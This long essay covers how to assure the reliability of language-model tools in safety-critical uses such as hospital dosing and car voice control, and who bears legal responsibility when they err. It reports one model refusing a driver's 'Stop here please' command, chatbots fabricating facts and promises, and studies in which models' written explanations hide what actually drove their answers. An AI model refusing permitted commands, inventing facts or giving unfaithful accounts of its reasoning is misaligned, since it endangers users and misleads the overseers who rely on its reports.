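The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers who follow it first define a safety function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. They then work out how much the function must reduce the risk. In an example from IEC (2022), a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces the frequency of a fatal accident from about once in 10 years to about once in 800 years.

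The standard has four safety integrity levels. Level 1 cuts a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 4 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. It also covers medical devices and decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety, so the standard could in principle apply to a hospital's dosing tool.

Systems that run continuously have hourly targets for dangerous failures. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, level 4 means between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. The British safety regulator, HSE, treats one in a billion hours as the lowest rate anyone can claim for such a system.

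Aviation uses the same figure for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to accident records, in which aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The objective became fewer than one accident in the same number of hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each was a hundredth of the total. In US law, the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

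Aircraft designers can't rely on these numbers alone. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, they must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tool fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. Its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

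(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials to show that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all.

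The table applies the rule to the least demanding rate at each level of IEC 61508.

| Safety integrity level | Failures per use | Clean trials needed | Failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

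A tool that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A tool with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance.

A hospital whose tool proposes 500 doses a day would collect 30,000 proposals in two months. But specialists would have to establish the right dose in every case, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. They would also make mistakes, probably more often than once in 10,000 cases, so many of the tool's apparent failures would be the specialists' errors.

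The trials must also resemble the cases the tool will handle. If one patient in 1,000 is a toddler on a blood-filtering machine, the 30,000 trials include about 30 such children. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for these children is below about 10%.

Even the target of 1 in 10,000 is not very strict for a busy tool. At 500 doses a day, it allows a dangerous proposal every 20 days on average.

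### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

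They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as its bugs are removed. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and projected it down to the required failure rate. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 about the limits of what anyone can establish about software that needs ultra-high dependability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their paper and notes that IEC 61508 itself recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

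Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough to meet the same target. A dosing tool is closer to this case than to a flight computer, because testers can run it on old records much faster than new patients arrive. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, and for doses this takes longer than running the tool.

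Engineers often get around the limits of testing by combining parts that are only moderately reliable. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs and the system follows the majority. If the failures are independent, any given pair of programs fails together once in a trillion runs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs.

Separately written versions of a program do not usually fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. If two versions fail together only once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

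Language models share failures too. In Dasu and colleagues' test, 33 of the 270 impossible programming requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. If the models had failed independently, each at the average rate of 54%, the expected number would have been about 0.1. A program that compares answers could still catch some of these failures, because models may invent different things. But a hospital that asks three models for a dose cannot multiply their error rates to estimate how often all three will be wrong. Under the FAA's guidance, failures count as one unless someone can show that they are independent.

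### Why generative models are harder to test

Engineers say a system fails when it departs from its specification. Specifications are a weak point even for ordinary control systems. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents in which 44% of the failures were caused mainly by problems in the specification. A general language model has no specification for dosing. A hospital could write one, for example by requiring the tool to propose a dose that a panel of specialists would accept, but the specialists may disagree with one another.

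The range of inputs is also much wider. A pressure controller receives a number within known limits, while a tool that reads doctors' notes can receive any sentence. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task can change whether a model gets it right. Doctors may also write differently once they know a model reads their notes, and then the test cases no longer represent the notes the tool receives.

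If the developer replaces the model, the hospital has to start counting again. Retraining does more than remove a bug from the old model, so even the trend that Butler and Finelli examined would not apply. The hospital can insist on keeping one version, but that version's known faults would then remain.

The hospital usually knows little about how the developer built the model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that carmakers could previously require suppliers of machine-learning systems to document every stage, from collecting data to testing. A company that buys access to a general model has little control over these stages, so it has to rely more on testing the model and monitoring it in use.

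### Estimating reliability for a particular use

One response is to measure reliability for a stated mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a model will complete its next n tasks without a failure. The method combines test results with what assessors believed beforehand. Because assessors may reasonably disagree, it uses a range of starting beliefs and reports a range of estimates.

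In a simplified example, an optimist expects a dosing tool to fail once in 1,000 cases, and a pessimist expects it to fail once in 10. Each belief is given the same weight as having already seen one failure in that many cases. The tool is then tested on 1,000 cases and gets them all right. The optimist's estimate becomes 1 in 2,000 and the pessimist's 1 in 1,010. In the standard model for such updates, the chance of another 1,000 cases without a failure is 67% for the optimist and 50% for the pessimist. The evidence has brought their estimates much closer together, but neither can be confident that the tool will treat the next 1,000 patients without a failure.

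Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the full method to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two sets of programming problems and two reading tests. The method can also use results on one kind of programming to help estimate reliability on another. GPT-4o answered about 91% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on the other. It would therefore answer about 87% of a user's questions correctly if nine-tenths were like the first test and the rest like the second, but only about 59% if those proportions were reversed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change in the mix lowers the figure only from 89% to 85%, a difference between the models that a single benchmark score would not show.

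The paper's results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. Its table gives GPT-4o the lowest score of the four models on the harder reading test, but its description of the reliability curves ranks GPT-4o second. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the method works than of how reliable these models are. The experiment also based its mix of tasks on the sizes of the datasets, so a hospital would have to measure its own mix.

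The method assumes that the model has no memory of earlier tasks, so it does not apply to agents or long conversations. Every model failed on at least 9% of the questions in every test. For a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the answer would still depend heavily on the assessors' starting beliefs after a few thousand trials without a failure.

### Voice commands in a car

Feakins and colleagues looked for dangerous failures instead of estimating how common they were. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a driver speaks, a program transcribes the words, and a language model selects a command for the car. In a laboratory, they spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models.

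When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a message that it could not assist with the request. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and the model still selected a move to the left lane.

Some replies were also far too slow. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at 108 km/h travels about 55 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds, during which the car would travel about three kilometres. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that write out long reasoning are unsuitable for this task, which is a problem because reasoning also reduces many kinds of error.

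The models chose the same command as a simple keyword program in 57% to 70% of cases, but this agreement does not measure how often they were right. For "Please speed up", the keyword program and all four models chose a change to the left lane.

Thirty commands are far too few to show that a system is safe, since even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. But they are enough to show that a hazard exists, and a car that may refuse to stop needs another way to stop even if it refuses only once in 30,000 commands.

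### The safety case

Developers of critical systems usually present all their evidence, including test results, in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below and evidence at the bottom. A reason to doubt any part is called a defeater. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a defeater can contradict a claim or cast doubt on the reasoning behind it.

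A safety case for the dosing tool might include these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The tool is acceptably safe for proposing doses of five antibiotics to adults, if a pharmacist approves each one |
| Context | One hospital, one version of the model, and a named source for each patient's weight and kidney function |
| Argument | The hospital has controlled every hazard it identified, including overdoses, underdoses, allergies and mixed-up patients |
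| Evidence | Trials on past records, tests of the dose limits, and the share of planted errors that pharmacists catch |
| Defeater | The trials included hardly any patients on dialysis |

If the hospital cannot answer the defeater, it can collect more evidence or exclude dialysis patients from the claim. Excluding them is often easier, but it is legitimate only if something actually stops staff from using the tool for those patients.

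Feakins and colleagues drew up part of such a case for voice control, covering only late steering, but could not complete it. They lacked adequate evidence that a language model would respond in time, and it was unclear how a safety monitor would recognise a response that went against the driver's intentions. An incomplete case is still useful because it shows the developer what is missing.

### Limits enforced by a separate check

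Since testing can't show that a model almost never fails, engineers can follow the FAA's approach and assume that it will fail. A simpler program checks each action the model proposes against fixed limits before the system carries it out. If the action breaks a limit, the program blocks it and a safe fallback takes over. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) argues that such guards let engineers understand a system's safety with limited knowledge of its components.

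The program can be small enough for engineers to test thoroughly or even prove correct. For the hospital, it might look up the patient's weight, kidney function and allergies, and compare the proposed dose with a table that pharmacists have approved. Take the 10 kg toddler from the earlier study, for whom the literature supports 800–1,200 mg of meropenem a day:

| Proposal | What the check does |
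|---|---|
| 10,000 mg of meropenem a day | Blocks it |
| 400 mg of meropenem a day | Blocks it only if the table has a minimum as well as a maximum |
| A drug to which the record lists an allergy | Blocks it |
| A permitted dose of an antibiotic that does not work against this infection | Lets it through |
| A permitted dose for a child who has a virus and needs no antibiotic | Lets it through |
| A dose that fits the weight in the record, which a nurse entered wrongly | Lets it through |

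The second row resembles Claude's error in that study, which a check that only prevented overdoses would have allowed. The errors in the last three rows get through even if the check works perfectly, because the proposals break none of its rules. A wrong weight is a particular problem because the model and the check both use it. Hospital staff could weigh the child again, which the program cannot do.

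Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and 60% of the dangerous ones break a limit. A check that catches every broken limit would still leave one dangerous proposal in 2,500, or one every five days at 500 doses a day. To reduce that to one in 10,000, pharmacists would have to catch three quarters of the remaining dangerous proposals, which look normal because the doses are within the limits. Penda's clinicians caught only about 42% of harmful advice.

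The hospital can therefore make a strong claim that no patient will receive more than a certain amount of a drug, but only a much weaker claim that patients will receive the right drug. It could add more rules, such as one that blocks any antibiotic if laboratory tests show that the bacteria are resistant to it. But treatment often has to begin before the laboratory results arrive, and every new rule can also block a treatment that a patient needs.

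The fallback needs as much thought as the check. A car that stops in the fast lane is not safe, and neither is a child with a severe infection who gets no antibiotic because a program blocked the dose. The hospital could have a pharmacist decide within 30 minutes, and give a standard first dose if none responds in time. It also needs enough pharmacists to review the blocked doses. If the check blocks 2% of 500 proposals a day, they will have ten extra decisions to make.

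*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists other hazards that engineers must consider for a drug pump, including a wrong flow rate, a blockage that the pump detects late and a misleading alarm. A check on the prescribed dose prevents none of these. The FAA's guidance likewise warns that one protective technique is seldom enough.

### Language models as authors of safety cases

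Safety cases take a lot of work. Yu and colleagues mention one for air traffic control that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Some researchers want language models to write parts of these cases, look for defeaters or review the result.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA surveyed 14 works, eight of which tested how well such uses worked. Some researchers quizzed a model on the notation for assurance arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce something that people had already written. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument) in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were much smaller than real safety cases, and they came from papers published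 before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody has shown that the tools work.

Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the tools could save much effort, because most of the work in a safety case is thinking and a model can save only the typing. Checking a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well engineers do the checking. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models have absorbed common patterns of argument and common defeaters, engineers could get much of the same benefit from a checklist.

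The proponents' own results support only modest uses. Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases and found that DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models detected some real weaknesses, but they also made things up and gave comments too general to be useful, so the researchers still want human reviewers. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that the models quickly produced useful lists of hazards but missed rare ones, which can be the most severe. They propose that a model prepare entries with links to the evidence, and that experts decide whether to accept them.

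The quality of a model's criticism is hard to measure. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used two experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a model had written. The experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases on whether a defeater for a car's cruise control gave a good reason for doubt. Chance would produce about as much agreement, given how often each expert awarded the top mark. Rohlinger and colleagues propose automatic grading and trained a program on the defeaters that both experts had rated the same. It scored 0.84 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. This makes the grading more consistent, but it can't show who is right when experts disagree, which is when a hospital would most need help.

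Bloomfield takes a position between the two sides, arguing that automation can help produce the document but may harm understanding of the system. In one experiment, Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and altered or lost the meaning of 36 (about 13%). For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". Translating the result back into English exposed many of these losses, but this check can miss an error that the model repeats when translating back.

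Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the same project's claims. Each found some that the other had missed. Neither found the one Bloomfield considered most important, although they found the general type. Bloomfield then estimated the total number of defeaters with a method biologists use to count fish. If two lists contain a and b items and share m, the estimated total is a × b/m. From a list of about 40 defeaters, this gave a total of about 70. Bloomfield calls the figure speculative, and it is probably too low, because models trained on similar text tend to find the same defeaters, which increases m.

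Bloomfield found the exchange with the models helpful but "somewhat addictive", and warns that it can replace thinking. If a model writes the first list of hazards, safety engineers may never look for the ones it left out. They could reduce this danger by finishing their own list first, as Penda's clinicians do with a diagnosis, and then asking the model what they have missed. A bad suggestion would then waste some of their time, and a good one might reveal a hazard they had overlooked.

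## Who answers for a wrong decision

A system that meets its reliability target will still fail sometimes, and then somebody has to answer for the harm. Suppose the hospital's tool proposes the usual dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys, a doctor signs the order, and the patient loses their hearing. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility lies with the doctor, the managers who bought the tool, the company that built it, or the one that supplied its language model. Courts have only begun to decide who must pay.

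### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases nobody is responsible for a machine's wrong decision. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. A machine that learns can't have such a manual, because nobody can predict its future behaviour from the numbers in its network. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

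One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Who is responsible when it wrongly tells somebody that they have cancer? An expert could confirm each diagnosis, but Matthias rejects this because the program is meant for places that have no expert. His objection doesn't apply to a hospital with doctors on the ward.

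Whether the doctor who signed the wrong dose is responsible depends on their working conditions. If the screen showed the kidney results beside the dose and the doctor had five minutes to review them, the doctor had both knowledge and control, and is therefore responsible by Matthias's test. But if the hospital expects one doctor to approve all 500 doses in an eight-hour shift, the doctor has about 58 seconds for each. A doctor who has no time to open the file has little control over the dose, even after signing for it.

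The argument is weaker for the managers. Much of it concerns machines that keep learning while in use, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed until the developer replaces the model, so a hospital can test the version it will use. Matthias also dismisses statistics about a machine's performance because they don't guarantee that it will avoid errors, but people often answer for risks they can foresee only statistically. If a manager knows roughly how often the tool proposes a dangerous dose, a review board can ask why the manager accepted that rate, even though the manager couldn't predict which patients would be affected.

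### Blaming the nearest person

People usually find someone to blame for a failure, even when nobody had full control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

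Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

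The doctor with 58 seconds per dose is in a similar position. If investigators look only at who signed, they will find a lapse, and the managers who set the workload will not have to explain themselves. Not everyone who signs should be excused, since a doctor with plenty of time may simply not have looked. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know how many orders the doctor had to review, what the screen showed, and whether the hospital discouraged doctors from rejecting proposals.

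### Whether choosing to delegate closes the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, because somebody chose to hand the task to the machine. In a doctoral thesis, Porter traces responsibility to the people who made that choice, even though they later had no control over the system. They also deserve blame if the purpose did not justify the risk. This account works well when an AI agent orders drugs by itself, because managers chose to use it.

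It can be hard to assign blame when a doctor signs off on a decision informed by an AI system. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than the radiologist's is highly confident that it is benign. The radiologist defers to the system and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. The radiologist still made the decision, weighing two opinions and choosing the one more likely to be right. Putting all the blame on them seems unfair, although they would have ordered the biopsy without the system.

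Lang and colleagues think that part of the responsibility in such a case belongs to nobody, and that those involved should take it on voluntarily. Hospitals and their staff would explain decisions to patients and answer for past harm, while developers would anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. The proposal divides the work sensibly, but it is a weak safeguard for patients. By the paper's own account, a company that refused would act wrongly but not be blameworthy, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to refuse.

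Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the real difficulty is having too many responsible people. He distinguishes answering for harm from deserving blame for it. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous to walk away, and the parents may demand an account of what happened. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes harm that they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. Engineers, testers, regulators and users can all meet this condition, and one person's duty to answer doesn't disappear because others share it.

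Kiener's view suits a hospital best, because accountability in Bovens's sense starts with an explanation, and blame comes later if at all. Its weakness is practical, since people who all owe an answer can all point to one another. A hospital can reduce this problem by settling, before it switches the tool on, who will answer which questions:

| Who answers | What they decided | What a review board could ask |
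|---|---|---|
| The doctor | To sign this dose | Did you look at the kidney results? |
| The hospital's managers | To buy the tool and set the workload | Why did each dose get 58 seconds? |
| The company that built the tool | What the screen shows, and for which patients | Why were the kidney results on another page? |
| The model's developer | To release and update the model | Did you warn customers before the update? |

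### What courts have decided

The best-known rulings on false statements by generative models and chatbots concern fares, reputations and a university campus. None involves a physical injury, but the companies raised defences that a hospital's suppliers might also use.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36. The airline then refused a refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel.

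Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

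A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia cannot set binding precedent, but California has legislated on the question. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a 2025 California statute stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault, so a developer sued in California over the wrong dose could not blame the model but could still blame the doctor.

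The Hangzhou Internet Court also started from the premise that a chatbot is not a legal person, but it ruled against the user. In June 2025, according to Sixth Tone, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

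The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, 2026) sets out the court's reasons. The promise did not bind the company, because AI cannot make a legal commitment. The chatbot was a service, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault, which strict liability for defective products would not have required. The company had warned users about errors and taken precautions against them, and Liang had shown no actual harm. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the court feared strict liability would hold back innovation. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final.

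Moffatt lost money by relying on information on an airline's website about the airline's own fares. In Liang's case, the court could identify no loss, and the statement was about another institution's campus. A patient who loses their hearing could easily show harm, but under the Hangzhou approach they would still have to prove that the company had been careless.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI relied on its warnings. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes at length. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT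 made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

The court's reasoning on negligence matters most for other cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce falsehoods. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, whatever care it took. OpenAI's expert called its precautions "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. Goldman points out that the largest company more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. Walters's case was so weak that the ruling leaves a great deal open. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that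 courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as people come to trust AI more.

On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), none of the linked sources made that connection, and Google had not responded adequately when the publishers demanded that it stop. The Decoder reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results, and rejected the argument that people can check the links. The case was on appeal in June. The injunction does not establish that Google would owe damages, because German courts can order a company to stop spreading a falsehood without finding it at fault, whereas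 a claim for damages generally requires fault.

The Georgia and Munich rulings come from different legal systems and concern people in different positions. In the Georgia case, the only reader, Riehl, had seen OpenAI's warnings. In the Munich case, the publishers could not protect themselves by reading a warning, because other people received the false statements. A doctor who uses a dosing tool is in Riehl's position, while the patient is closer to the publishers. Warnings may therefore protect a supplier much better against the doctor's complaints than against the patient's.

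### Oversight duties and product liability in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

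These rules would help the doctor in the crumple zone, because the hospital would have to justify how it organised the checking. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so lawyers could argue over whether 58 seconds counts as "support". Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers are often similarly vague, calling for human oversight without stating who should review the output, on what evidence, or with what power to overrule it.

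The duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A dosing tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

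An injured patient would seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, because the AI Act itself provides none. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the company withholds relevant evidence after a court orders its disclosure, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

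Under two provisions that apply to the wrong dose, a company cannot use a contract to escape this liability, and it cannot pay the patient less because a third party, such as the doctor, also made a mistake. The doctor's signature therefore no longer protects the manufacturer from the patient's claim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the third party afterwards.

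The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or a damaged reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Walters. A single wrong dose would not necessarily prove a defect, because the test is how much safety people may reasonably expect, and people do not expect a dosing tool to be perfect. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so a supplier might argue that a dose on a screen is only information. The patient could reply that software whose whole purpose is to propose safe doses is defective if it proposes dangerous ones. Courts have yet to rule on this under the new directive.

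### What professional regulators expect

Professional rules apply more directly to the person who signs. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued guidance on supervision in June 2026, but its code of conduct already required solicitors to supervise other people's legal work effectively and remain accountable for the work they supervise. The code was written with human colleagues in mind, but a solicitor who signs a model's draft adopts it as their own work and cannot shift responsibility to the model.

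In 2025, the regulator applied the same principle when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around a language model that helps clients recover small debts. The system does not propose case law, because the regulator considered the risk of fabrication too high. Named solicitors answer for all its output, so clients have somebody to question. But naming solicitors doesn't ensure that they have time to find the errors, as sanctions for invented citations at other firms have shown.

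### How contracts and insurance move the risk

Developers use their terms to pass much of the risk to customers. Under OpenAI's terms, which the think tank AEI quotes from the Walters case, users should not rely on output "as a sole source of truth" and should evaluate it for accuracy. The version for individual users that took effect in December 2024 also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, where the law allows such a cap.

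Hospitals negotiate their own contracts, but these often contain similar limits. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay an injured patient $2 million, and the hospital pays its supplier $100,000 a year under a contract that limits claims to one year's fees. The hospital can recover at most $100,000 from the supplier and would normally ask its insurer to cover the other $1.9 million.

Some insurers no longer want that risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, and that Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. If the hospital's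 policy contained such an exclusion, the hospital would have to pay the $1.9 million itself.

This arrangement makes some sense because the hospital knows its patients and controls how its staff use the tool. But the hospital has little control over the model itself, so it may have to pay for an error it could not prevent. Insurance can also encourage measurement. In 2025, the company Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs markedly worse than it did at the start, which requires someone to have measured its initial performance.

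### Whether a model can give its reasons

An injured patient who asks why the dose was wrong wants to know both how it came about and what justified giving it. Kiener's answerability concerns justification, which only people can provide because only they had a duty to the patient. A model might still help explain how the dose came about if the reasons it states are the ones that produced its answer.

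A language model's explanation of its answer often leaves out what influenced that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to questions, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written explanations made the wrong answers look reasonable and almost never mentioned the cue.

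Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are better at disclosing what influenced the answer, but they still often leave it out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and hints are an artificial test. But a doctor's note that reads "probably needs the standard dose" could influence a model's answer in the same way, and the model's explanation might cite only the patient's weight.

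Anthropic's work on tracing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku partly explains why this happens. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

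Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needed those steps to get there, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word to count its letters. A stated reason can be useful even if it did not produce the answer. If the tool writes that the kidneys are clearing the drug at a quarter of the normal rate and that the guideline therefore halves the dose, a doctor can check both claims. If both are correct, the doctor can give that reason as their own, and it justifies the dose however the model reached it.

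### What records can reconstruct

Records are a firmer basis for an inquiry than a model's explanation of its own output. A hospital can save the exact text the model received, including its standing instructions and any documents the search found. It can also save the model's version and settings, the proposal, what the screen showed, how long the doctor had it open, and what the doctor changed. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the kidney results reached the model and whether the doctor had a realistic chance to notice the error.

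They can also run the case again with one detail changed. Suppose the tool proposes the usual dose in 90 of 100 runs on the original file, and in 91 of another 100 after they change the kidney results to normal. The kidney results evidently made little difference to the proposal, whatever reasons the tool gave. This test gives the patient a much better answer than asking the model would, although it doesn't reveal the calculation inside the network.

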